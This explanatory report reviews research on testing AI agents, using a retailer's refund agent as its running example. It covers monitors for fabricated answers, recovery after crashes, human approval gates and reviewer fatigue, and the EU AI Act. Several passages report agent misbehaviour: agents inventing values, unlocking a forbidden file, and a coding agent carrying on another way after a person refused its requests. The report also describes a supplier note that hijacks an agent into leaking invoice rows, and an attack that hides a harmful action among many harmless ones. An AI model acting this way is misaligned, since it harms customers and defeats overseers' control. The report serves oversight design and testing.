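Telling the agents never to state a value they hadn't obtained from a tool lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%. It didn't help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%, because an agent that doesn't detect that its data is incomplete has no cue to apply the instruction. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised fabrication to 25.6%.

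Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watched each run after the first error and could send the agent corrections. Before the agent submitted its answer, ordinary code checked whether the main values appeared in any tool output and recalculated totals from the retrieved rows. A language model checked only whether the answer addressed the question. If an answer failed a check, the agent could revise it once. The researchers had first used a language model to judge whether answers were fabricated, but 39 of its 118 rejections were of correct answers and only 46 were of wrong ones.

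| All faults (%) | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Fabricated | 17.3 | 10.8 |
| Honest failure | 37.1 | 33.0 |

When tools returned partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor did nothing in 224 of those 324 runs because no error triggered it, and a total calculated from half the rows is consistent with the rows the agent received. The retailer would do better to have its tools report how many records exist along with the records they return, so that both the agent and the monitor can check whether any are missing.

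When the researchers let agents change the permissions on a forbidden file, DeepSeek-V4's success on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The study treats unlocking the file as recovery, but in a company it could be a serious failure, because somebody may have blocked the file on purpose. A company's test therefore needs to specify which repairs the agent may make, and count any others as damage.

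### How 55 dollars becomes 110

When the reply to a refund request is lost, even a careful agent can't safely guess whether the payment succeeded. If it sends the request again, the customer may receive 110 dollars, but if it assumes that the payment succeeded, she may get nothing.

An idempotency key, a unique label that the agent's software attaches to each request, removes much of the risk of duplicate payments. When the payment service receives a label it already has, it returns the stored result instead of paying again.

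| Design | First request | Second request | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Pays 55 dollars | Pays 55 dollars | 110 dollars |
| Same key both times | Pays 55 dollars | Returns the first result | 55 dollars |
| New key after a restart | Pays 55 dollars | Pays 55 dollars | 110 dollars |

The case in the bottom row can occur when the software generates a random key, keeps it only in working memory and then crashes. After the restart, it generates a different key, so the service cannot match the two requests to the same refund. The key can also change if the software calculates it from the request. For example, if the request includes a reason, the model might write "damaged lamp" the first time and "lamp broken in transit" the second, which changes the key even though the order and amount are the same.

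A safer key is based on something that stays the same after a restart, such as the case number of the approved refund, and the software saves it before sending anything. To test this, the tester lets the payment go through, kills the agent's process before the reply arrives, restarts it and checks that only one payment was made. A second test uses two approved refunds to one customer for two identical lamps. Both should go through, but a key that identified only the customer and the amount would block the second.

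A good key prevents a second payment, but the agent still needs to know whether the first one happened. To find out, the software needs a ledger, a lasting record of each action it is about to take and whether that action finished. After a crash, it finds the unfinished refund in the ledger and looks up the key in the payment service's records, a step called reconciliation. If the payment is there, the software closes the case. If not, it resends the request with the same key, which is safe even if the first request was only slow. If it can't read the records, a person should take over.

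### What keys do without a ledger

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested these parts separately. Xu collected 96 responses from two language models, each proposing an action such as adding an alert, updating a support ticket or changing a case's status. A program then replayed the same proposals through several designs while injecting crashes, lost replies and other faults. A separate log recorded what happened in the target system, so the results didn't depend on the agent software's own reports.

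In one experiment, the target system carried out the action but its reply was lost or late. The table shows the results on Linux. The Windows results were the same, except that one trial is missing.

| Design | Action repeated (of 100) | Outcome left uncertain (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler designs | 66 | 100 |
| Keys and ledger, no reconciliation | 0 | 100 |
| Keys, ledger and reconciliation | 0 | 0 |

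The paper's title refers to the result in the middle row, where keys stopped every duplicate but the software still couldn't establish whether any of the actions had happened. The simpler designs repeated 66 actions instead of 100 because the other 34 were status changes that the target allowed only from a particular earlier status. Once the first change had gone through, the target rejected the repeat. The retailer could get the same protection by having its payment service refuse any refund on a case already marked as paid.

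In other fault tests, Xu removed the ledger and kept the keys. Xu found no duplicates in the 300 trials checked for them. In the 300 trials checked for recovery, which covered a different mix of faults, the system recovered in only 200, while the full design recovered in all 300. In a separate comparison of 170 trials, every action took effect, but the software had no record that it had finished. This version lacked several related features at once, so the result doesn't show which of them the system needed most.

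The full design was safer but handled only about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. It marked an action as finished only after saving evidence of the result, so when Xu made the saving fail, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. That may be the right choice for a refund, provided that somebody is told about the open case.

The thousands of trials reuse 24 cases, so the counts are less independent than they look. Xu also built both the software and the target system. The simpler designs had no means of recovery, so they were certain to fail to recover. No language model ran during the trials, so the study doesn't show what an agent would do if its software reported that a payment might or might not have gone through. These limits do little to weaken the finding that keys and reconciliation do different jobs, because that follows from how each works.

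### Undoing what the agent has done

Some failures leave a job half finished. Rollback returns a system to its earlier state, and a database can do this if the changes form a transaction, a group that takes effect completely or not at all. Suppose the agent has to mark the lamp as returned, close the complaint and update the stock count. The tester copies the database, makes the stock update fail and compares the result with the copy. Any difference in these records means part of the job was not undone. The log of the attempt should remain after the rollback, so the tester leaves it out of the comparison.

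Rollback can't retrieve money from the customer's bank account or an email she has read. In these cases the retailer needs compensation, a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as recovering the extra 55 dollars or sending a correction. Xu mentions compensation as background but doesn't test it. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) lists eight recovery actions, including retrying, replanning and escalating, and none of them reverses a completed step.

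A simple test of compensation starts with a customer who has agreed to return the lamp for a full refund instead of a replacement. The agent pays the refund and then tries to cancel the replacement, but the tester has set up the run so that the parcel has already left the warehouse. The customer will now have both the money and a new lamp. The company's policy might require the agent to arrange a return, or to ask a supervisor before taking any money back. The checker confirms that the agent followed the policy, that the compensating action happened once, and that the records still show the original payment. The tester should then repeat the run and also drop the reply to the compensating action, because the agent may retry and charge the customer twice, which is as bad as paying her twice.

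The same scenario tests whether the agent ordered its steps sensibly. If it had tried to cancel the replacement before paying, it would have had nothing to undo. Compensation also cannot restore a deleted database without a backup, and only a drill on the live system can show that the backup works.

### Stopping in time

An agent that keeps retrying indefinitely can also do damage, by flooding a struggling service with requests or leaving a customer waiting all day. Babu and Agrawal limit their software's recovery attempts, time and cost. The software also tries to identify the fault before responding, so it waits and retries after a timeout but corrects the call if the arguments were malformed.

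On 100 tasks with injected faults, this design succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for software that only retried and 93.8% for software that replanned the whole task. The gap was wider when each had only one recovery attempt.

| Success with one recovery attempt (%) | |
|---|---|
| Identify the fault, then respond | 94.0 |
| Plan the whole task again | 88.2 |
| Retry only | 85.3 |

It makes sense that choosing the right response matters most when there is only one chance. But the researchers designed both the faults and the categories their software uses to recognise them, and a real service can fail in ways that fit none of the categories. They also report that a verification step reduced undetected wrong answers to zero in a controlled test. That is far better than the monitor in the fabrication study did with partial data, perhaps because their verifier had better information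 to check answers against.

Sigdel and Baral score agents with S(k), the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* tool calls. If an agent completes three of four tasks, using 3, 6 and 12 calls, then S(4) is 25%, S(8) is 50% and S(16) is 75%. For their three hand-written programs, the score was 25% at every limit from 4 to 32 calls, so raising the limit within that range would not have helped. A flat score like this is a good reason to set a low limit and hand cases over sooner.

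For the retailer, two tests would cover both ways of getting this wrong. In the first, the payment service recovers after 20 seconds, and the agent should complete the refund. In the second, the service stays down, and the agent should stop within, say, three attempts and two minutes. The harness has to enforce these limits because a model may miscount. It also needs to leave the agent enough calls and time to report what happened before cutting it off.

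Finally, the tester should check the handover note. A useful one might read: "Supervisor approved 55 dollars. Payment request sent at 10:03, no reply. Payment records unavailable. Check them before sending again, and use the same key." A program can compare the approval, the time and the number of attempts with the tool log. The tester also needs to check that the note treats the payment as uncertain. An agent that writes "refund failed" has also made a false report, and someone who believes it may pay the customer twice.

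## Studies of people who approve agent actions

An approval gate protects a company only if the approver can stop a bad action. Five conditions must hold for the retailer's supervisor to stop a refund to the wrong order, and each needs its own test.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The agent asks at the right time | Give it matching refunds of 45 and 55 dollars, and check that it asks only about the second |
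| The supervisor can see the consequence | Show the usual approval request, then ask which order the money will go to and whether the retailer could get it back |
| The supervisor notices the error | Put a wrong order number in some requests and count how many the supervisor refuses |
| The supervisor has the time and authority to refuse | Repeat the test with forty requests waiting, and check whether refusals count against the supervisor's targets |
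| The refusal takes effect | Have the supervisor refuse, then check that the customer received no money, gift card or credit |

An approval must apply only to what the supervisor saw. If the amount changes from $55 to $75 after the approval, the software should require a new one.

### Whether the agent asks

In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) tested the first condition with 156 short scenarios. In each, the agent can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the Trash or deletes it permanently. Three computer science students labelled the right response, and ten models judged every scenario five times.

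Agreement with the students was a poor measure. A simple keyword rule that Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, whereas the models responded to the change in 46% to 71% of them. Changing a question's format also shifted one model's rate of choosing to act by 52.5 percentage points.

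Every model stopped to ask less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A tester therefore has to watch the agent work, because its judgment about when to ask is a poor guide to when it will ask.

Clear rules greatly helped the three models that Pochampally tested, which all scored at least 97.3% when a written policy settled the right decision. The retailer would do better to tell its agent "ask above 50 dollars" than "ask about risky refunds". Without such a rule, even people disagree. The students were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. When the user hadn't requested the action, the models almost always held back, but in 8 of 12 such cases most of the students would have let the agent go ahead.

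An agent can also ask too many questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) leaves three to five hidden gaps in the information for each programming or database task. An agent's score falls when it misses a gap or asks needless questions.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

A seeded-error experiment tests whether a supervisor notices mistakes. The tester plants known mistakes among real or realistic requests without telling the supervisor which requests contain them. Suppose the supervisor reviews 100 refund requests, and the tester has put the wrong order number in 10 of them. The supervisor refuses 6 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 sound requests.

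Catch rate = harmful requests refused / all harmful requests = 6/10 = 60%

False-alarm rate = sound requests refused / all sound requests = 9/90 = 10%

Both rates are necessary because a supervisor who refused every request would have a perfect catch rate. The third measure is review time, measured from opening the request to deciding on it. Queue time belongs in a separate column because a request can wait all afternoon and then be reviewed in two seconds.

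Ten planted errors are too few for a firm conclusion, because a supervisor who caught six of them could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. If the tester plants errors in a live queue, the software must block those requests even when the supervisor approves them, or payments will go to the wrong people.

*EduPanel* (2026) used this method with experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They caught 55% of ratings that were wrong by four points but only 29% of those wrong by two. A test for the retailer should therefore include refunds of 65 dollars as well as 5,500. The experts also rarely revised their own ratings, though they often recognised the AI's mistakes. The tester should record the supervisor's decision as well as any doubts, because the refusal is what matters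 at an approval gate.

Researchers knew about such lapses long before anyone built agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review work on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, so they are least prepared when it fails.

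### Showing the consequence

Sometimes a reviewer misses an error because the approval request doesn't show it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A hostile note from a supplier leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can't tell from the request that the file contains what the user wanted to keep private.

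The study, from November 2026, compared four approval screens. The first briefly described the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and described their combined effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. This screen didn't indicate whether the effect broke the rules.

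Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, 20 for each screen. Each made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them about harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues report how many requests people approved, and the catch and false-alarm rates below are calculated from those counts.

| Screen | Catch rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Median decision time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0 | 8.3 | 16.3 |
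| Exact tool call | 56.7 | 10.0 | 23.4 |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5 | 12.5 | 38.6 |
| Linked events and consequence | 75.8 | 14.2 | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the gain from organising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, reviewers approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests with the consequence screen than with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They also decided about five seconds faster with the consequence screen. When a violation depended on several linked steps, the consequence screen didn't help, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

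Better screens also led people to refuse more sound requests, which matters when harmful ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and the study's rates hold. With the short description, reviewers would catch 4 or 5 harmful requests and block about 80 sound ones. With the consequence screen, they would catch 7 or 8 and block about 140, and each decision would take twice as long. The retailer might accept the extra refusals and time for large refunds but not for small ones.

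The volunteers saw correct statements of the consequence, but a working system has to produce those statements itself. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring software detected 107 of 120 violations, so some harmful requests would have reached a reviewer with no useful warning. When the software could block actions directly, one agent's harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, and its completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. That is a good reason to let software enforce any rule it can check, although the test used the researchers' own attacks and assumed that the software could monitor everything the agent did.

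Many products still show approvers little about what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

More information doesn't guarantee a better check either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, so they would have looked diligent in an activity log, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new screen listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate,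 which a company that judged the screen by speed or confidence would have missed.

### Approving each action or setting rules

A company can also reduce the number of decisions people have to make. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent. In the first, the user had to approve every action. In the second, a model reviewed each action and passed doubtful ones to the user. In the third, the user set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

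The 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The time in the table includes time spent writing the rules.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
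|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked (%) | 59.6 | 53.9 | 39.6 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent (seconds) | 142.1 | 120.0 | 128.8 |

People completed 94.1% of the necessary actions when they approved each action and 96.9% with automated review, and completion was also high with user-written rules. The rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval after adjustment, and about 14.5 points less than automated review, though the latter difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Compared with per-action approval, the rules reduced the number of requests but did not reliably save time.

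The rules gave weak protection because participants set 114 of 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through. Every private-information action in the simulation was overreach, so choosing "never" for that category would have blocked nothing legitimate, but only 10 of 35 people did. They didn't know that in advance, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice.

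Not every approval is necessarily a missed error. Yan classified an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, but users may decide they want travel insurance after all. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. These participants may not have made a mistake, unlike a supervisor who approves a refund to the wrong order.

The comparison is also limited because Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment, though the result was similar without them. The automated reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the user, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when such a reviewer misses one. Participants felt equally in control in all three groups, so a satisfaction survey is a poor substitute for counting the actions they blocked.

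### Months of daily use

Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes and risked nothing of their own. Those in the consequence study spent about 20 minutes, and every second request was harmful. Neither experiment can show how people behave after a thousand approvals, whether they stay alert when a harmful request comes once a month, whether they would improve their rules with experience, or whether they would start skipping consequence statements.

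Records of real reviews cover longer periods but don't include known errors. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

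Yu and colleagues think habit and workload explain the rise in approvals better than justified trust does. Their main evidence is that the people whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better agent code would have the same effect, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems has less to comment on and more reason to approve. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly and that developers updated the agents during the period. Approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about everything, but this is also consistent with the agents having improved.

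The time data is equally hard to interpret. The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of this was probably time in the queue. Researchers could settle whether reviewers became less careful by planting defects in the code and checking whether the same reviewers caught fewer of them after six months. A drop would mean they had become less careful, regardless of any change in the agents' code.

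Practitioners' accounts give some reason to expect people to review requests less carefully over time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports on interviews with 18 people who use agents in software work and a survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. This is approval fatigue, in which repeated requests lead people to pay less attention to each one.

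Time pressure had a similar effect. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something described having the agent generate it, testing that it worked, and shipping it without reading it. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes reduced or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. Approvals given under these conditions are poor evidence of what people want, so software that learns preferences from past clicks could start to allow actions automatically because someone approved them when tired or rushed.

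People were more careful when they couldn't easily undo an action. About 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and some interviewees relied on backups to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that each request should show whether the user can reverse the action and how. For the retailer, a refund request could state that the refund is final once the bank accepts it, and a request to close a complaint could state that a supervisor can reopen it at any time.

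Several interviewees also found that what an agent is permitted to do can differ from what the user intended. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether this respected the refusals. When the retailer's supervisor refuses a refund, the software therefore needs to record whether the refusal covers only that payment or any compensation.

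Respondents described their own behaviour and may have made it sound better than it was. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages don't represent all software workers, let alone supervisors in a shop.

### How many requests one person can review

If attention runs out, more requests for approval could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a mathematical model. No people took part. A language model gives each proposed action a risk score, and every action above a chosen threshold goes to a simulated reviewer whose reliability is

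r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has already handled and *C* is the number they can handle before tiring. When *C* is 25, the reviewer is fully reliable at first, 60% reliable after 45 requests and 20% reliable from 65 onwards.

Turan ran 125 possible actions of a coding agent through the model. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send was 72%. The model also suggests that an attacker could target the gate by burying one harmful action among many harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time if the software sent most routine actions to the reviewer, and never if it sent about a quarter of them.

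Turan makes clear that these results depend on the assumed fatigue curve. The simulated reviewer starts out making no errors and never recovers after a break. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 55% of harmful requests with the short description, in sessions of only 12 decisions, so fatigue can't be the whole problem.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day, of which 4 are harmful. A supervisor who reviews all 200 catches 30% of the harmful ones, or 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 a day on average. Now suppose software selects 20 actions for review, including 3 of the 4 harmful ones. With more time for each action, the supervisor catches 90% of those 3, or 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 a day on average. The shortlist more than doubles the number caught, even though one harmful action goes through unreviewed.

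The advantage depends on both assumptions. If the software found only one of the four, the supervisor would catch at most one, fewer than the 1.2 expected from reviewing everything. If it found three, the supervisor would need a catch rate above 40% to do better. A shorter list may not improve the catch rate. In Yan's experiment, automated review cut the requests from 18 to 10 and kept all seven overreach actions, but people blocked slightly fewer of them. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't refute the argument, but the retailer would have to measure whether the catch rate rises from 30% to 90%. It should also have someone check a random sample of the 180 actions left off the list to find out what the software misses.

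### Can better design restore attention?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make it harder for people to oversee them. Agents produce more than users can read, interrupt them with repeated requests, and take over the work that would have kept users' judgement sharp. Developers may then worsen the problem by training agents on the approvals of tired people, which would reward output that is easy to approve without careful review.

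The evidence for this argument is uneven. The practitioners' accounts support the claim about overload, and the rise in code approvals is at least compatible with it. The evidence that people lose skills comes mostly from other kinds of automation and AI use, and the training loop is a hypothesis. The consequence study counts against the strongest version of the argument, because better information raised the catch rate from 45% to at least 67.5%. Design can evidently re-engage reviewers, though the study showed this only over 20 minutes.

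Mitchell and colleagues propose several changes to how companies review agent actions. Reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the agent's. For example, a supervisor at a retailer could enter the order number from a customer's complaint before the screen shows the one the agent chose, which would make a mismatch hard to overlook. Companies could plant errors in everyday work and give reviewers a break or a different task when they start missing the errors. They could also rotate reviewers, stop setting targets for the number of approvals, and make sure that nobody reviews work they benefit from approving.

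All of these have drawbacks. People tend to dislike systems that slow them down, and constantly measuring reviewers is workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes. Planted errors also add requests to the queue that the company is trying to shorten.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while it works. This difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation, and the rising approvals in the code reviews could be an example of it. There is also good reason to doubt the objection that better tools alone will solve the problem, because the screen made people faster and more confident but no more accurate.

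The proposals are plausible, but none of these studies tests them on people who approve agent actions for months. A company could test them by randomly assigning some supervisors to rotation and planted errors with feedback, while others keep the usual screen. It would then compare how many planted errors each group caught in the first month and the sixth.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse what the system does.

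These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. A refund agent would probably fall into neither group, but an agent that screened the retailer's job applicants would fall into the first.

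Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can. A provider could supply a clear screen and a working stop button, and the supervisor might still approve forty requests without opening them.

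## Measurements on agents in use

Once its agent handles real cases, the retailer can check whether it serves actual customers as well as it served simulated ones, and whether supervisors open requests before approving them. But mistakes now cost money, and nobody knows the right answer to most cases in advance. The retailer can still run the tests below, each with its own safeguard.

| Test | Failure it can reveal | Main safeguard |
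|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | The agent mishandles requests that the simulated workplace never included | Block every change and every outgoing message |
| Limited release | A new version does worse with real customers | Return to the old version at a limit set in advance |
| Test records in memory and documents | The agent uses an outdated fact or shows a note to the wrong person | Use accounts that can't receive real money |
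| Planted errors in the approval queue | Supervisors approve wrong requests | Block the request even after approval |
| Stop drill | Actions continue after somebody stops the agent | Have staff ready to take over open cases |
| Restore drill | The backup is incomplete, too old or unusable | Restore to a separate system |

### Shadow runs and limited release

In a shadow run, the agent receives a copy of each real request while a person or the existing system does the work. The agent can read the live records, but a program between it and its tools logs every attempted change without carrying it out. A retailer testing an agent that handles refunds, for example, then compares the refund the agent proposed with the one its staff paid. Where they differ, the staff may have made the mistake, so somebody else should judge both refunds without knowing which one the agent proposed.

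The comparison is valid only until the agent does something that would have changed what happened next. If the agent asks for photographs, the customer never sees the question. If it attempts a refund, the program has to return either an error, which may cause a retry, or a false confirmation, which the payment records will contradict. Replaying old conversations to a new model has a similar limit, because users adapt their requests to the answers they get, as Li explains in *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026).

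The shadow agent also needs its own copy of the memory. Otherwise it could save a note that it had paid 55 dollars, and the live agent might rely on that note later.

Some companies only allow the agent to make proposals. One team interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) has an agent that investigates faults and writes bug reports for engineers but can't change the live systems.

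In a limited release, the agent's actions take effect, but only for a small share of cases. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Brazilian digital bank Nubank starts each new version of its support agents on 1% to 5% of traffic and watches satisfaction, errors and escalations. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives 10% as an example share and recommends automatic rollback if the new version's results get worse.

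The retailer should randomly assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to one version, because an agent's notes from one conversation affect the next. It also has to decide beforehand what will end the trial, such as one duplicate payment. Rollback restores the old software, but it doesn't recover money or remove notes that the new version saved. A small release can also easily miss rare failures.

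The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) advises companies to begin with work where errors do little harm and can be reversed, and to widen an agent's authority as evidence accumulates. But the evidence has to be relevant to the new authority. For example, the retailer can't learn from a month of faultless 20-dollar refunds whether the agent asks for approval above 50 dollars.

### Test records in live systems

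The retailer can also repeat the planted-fact test in its live database, using a fictional customer whose refund rises from 40 to 55 dollars. The payment service identifies her account and records the request without sending money. If the agent requests a refund of 40 dollars, its memory has failed with the volume of notes it handles in actual use.

A test record can also reveal leaks. The tester adds a fraud note containing a phrase that occurs nowhere else, and software searches all outgoing messages and all other customers' records for it. For document search, the tester can store two versions of a policy for a product that doesn't exist, so that neither version affects a real case. The agent shouldn't be able to see which records are tests, and the retailer should leave these records out of its sales and complaint figures.

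These checks are most useful when they run often. Jackson and Khan, of the Vector Institute in Canada, describe nightly tests of a data-analysis agent that catch faults introduced by new instructions, models or tools. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the same automatic checks before release and in live use, and investigating when the results differ.

Jackson and Khan also warn developers against rewriting an agent's instructions to fix individual test failures, because the agent may then pass those tests without getting better at anything else. The retailer could use one set of fictional customers to find faults and keep another only for measurement.

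The retailer can check whether supervisors stay alert over months by planting a few wrong order numbers in the live queue each week. Supervisors should know that it does this. If managers punish missed errors, supervisors may protect themselves by refusing sound requests, so the retailer should also track the false-alarm rate.

### Stop and restore drills

A stop drill checks whether the agent's actions end when somebody stops it. The tester starts several test refunds, so that one is waiting for a supervisor, another is about to reach the payment service and a third is due for a retry in five minutes. The person who would be on duty in an emergency then uses the stop control.

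In a shutdown drill, the tester records how long the person stopping the agent took to find the control and when the agent's last action reached any system. The tester has to keep watching the payment records after the agent appears to have stopped, because a payment already in a queue may still go through, or a scheduled retry may start the agent again an hour later. The tester should also confirm that every unfinished case reaches a member of staff.

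In a restore drill, the retailer loads its latest backup onto a separate system and checks whether the orders, approvals and agent notes are complete. It measures how long this takes and how much recent work is missing. The system must have no connection to the payment service or customers' email, or the restored agent may act on old cases.

Events after the backup cause the most trouble. Suppose the retailer backs up its database at 9:00, the agent pays a 55-dollar refund at 10:03, and the database fails at noon. The restored records show the refund as approved but unpaid, so the agent could pay it again. The drill should include such a payment and test whether the software checks the payment service's records before the agent resumes.

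Restoring a backup can also undo a deletion. If the customer asked the agent at 10:30 to forget her phone number, restoring the 9:00 backup brings the number back, and the retailer has to delete it again. The retailer can remove a poisoned note by restoring an old backup, but only if it knows when the note arrived.

### What the log has to record

To trace a failure, the retailer needs entries that share one case number and cover each stage of the work.

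| Log field | Question it answers about a wrong refund |
|---|---|
| Document and version | Did the agent read the current refund policy? |
| Memory record, its source and date | Did the amount come from the customer, a colleague or a hostile document? |
| Tool arguments and reply | What order number and amount did the agent send, and what came back? |
| Approver and the request as shown | Who accepted it, and did the agent then do what that person saw? |
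| Time spent | How long was the request open before the decision? |
| End state | What do the payment records show? |

Suppose the customer complains that she received 40 dollars instead of 55. The end state confirms that she was paid 40 dollars, and the tool arguments show that the agent requested that amount, so the payment service was not at fault. The fault was in retrieval, because the memory entries show that the search returned only the note from her first conversation, although the store also held a newer note with 55 dollars.

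The log needs to record time in the queue separately from time spent reviewing. It should also record the versions of the model and its instructions, because nobody can rerun the case without them. Nubank gives each part of an agent's instructions its own version number and logs the inputs, outputs, delays and errors of every tool call.

Such a log stores private information. Gupta and colleagues mask sensitive fields, restrict access and limit how long the bank keeps the records. The retailer can log a document's number and version instead of copying its text, if it keeps the old version.

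### Why common rates are ambiguous

Approval rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a careful supervisor and a careless one can have the same rate. Suppose each receives 1,000 requests, 30 of them harmful, and approves 97%. The careful supervisor refuses exactly the 30 harmful requests, while the careless one refuses 30 at random and catches about one harmful request (30 × 3% = 0.9).

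An agent's escalation rate may fall because the agent solves more cases or because it guesses where it used to ask. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise customers' satisfaction with its agent by passing difficult cases and frustrated customers to people. Doing so would also raise the escalation rate.

Customers don't complain about errors they don't notice or are happy with. Someone who receives 110 dollars instead of 55 has little reason to write in. The retailer therefore has to check a random sample of cases without complaints against its payment records.

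Even a plain success rate can mislead, because a better agent may attract harder work. Li illustrates this with two invented email-writing models. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but on difficult requests the older model succeeds 30% of the time and the newer one 70%. The newer model also writes excellent drafts more often, which encourages users to give it a difficult request next.

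| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the first round, all routine (%) | 90 | 90 |
| Routine requests in the second round | 80 | 10 |
| Difficult requests in the second round | 10 | 80 |
| Success in the second round (%) | 83.3 | 72.2 |
| Average of both rounds (%) | 86.7 | 81.1 |

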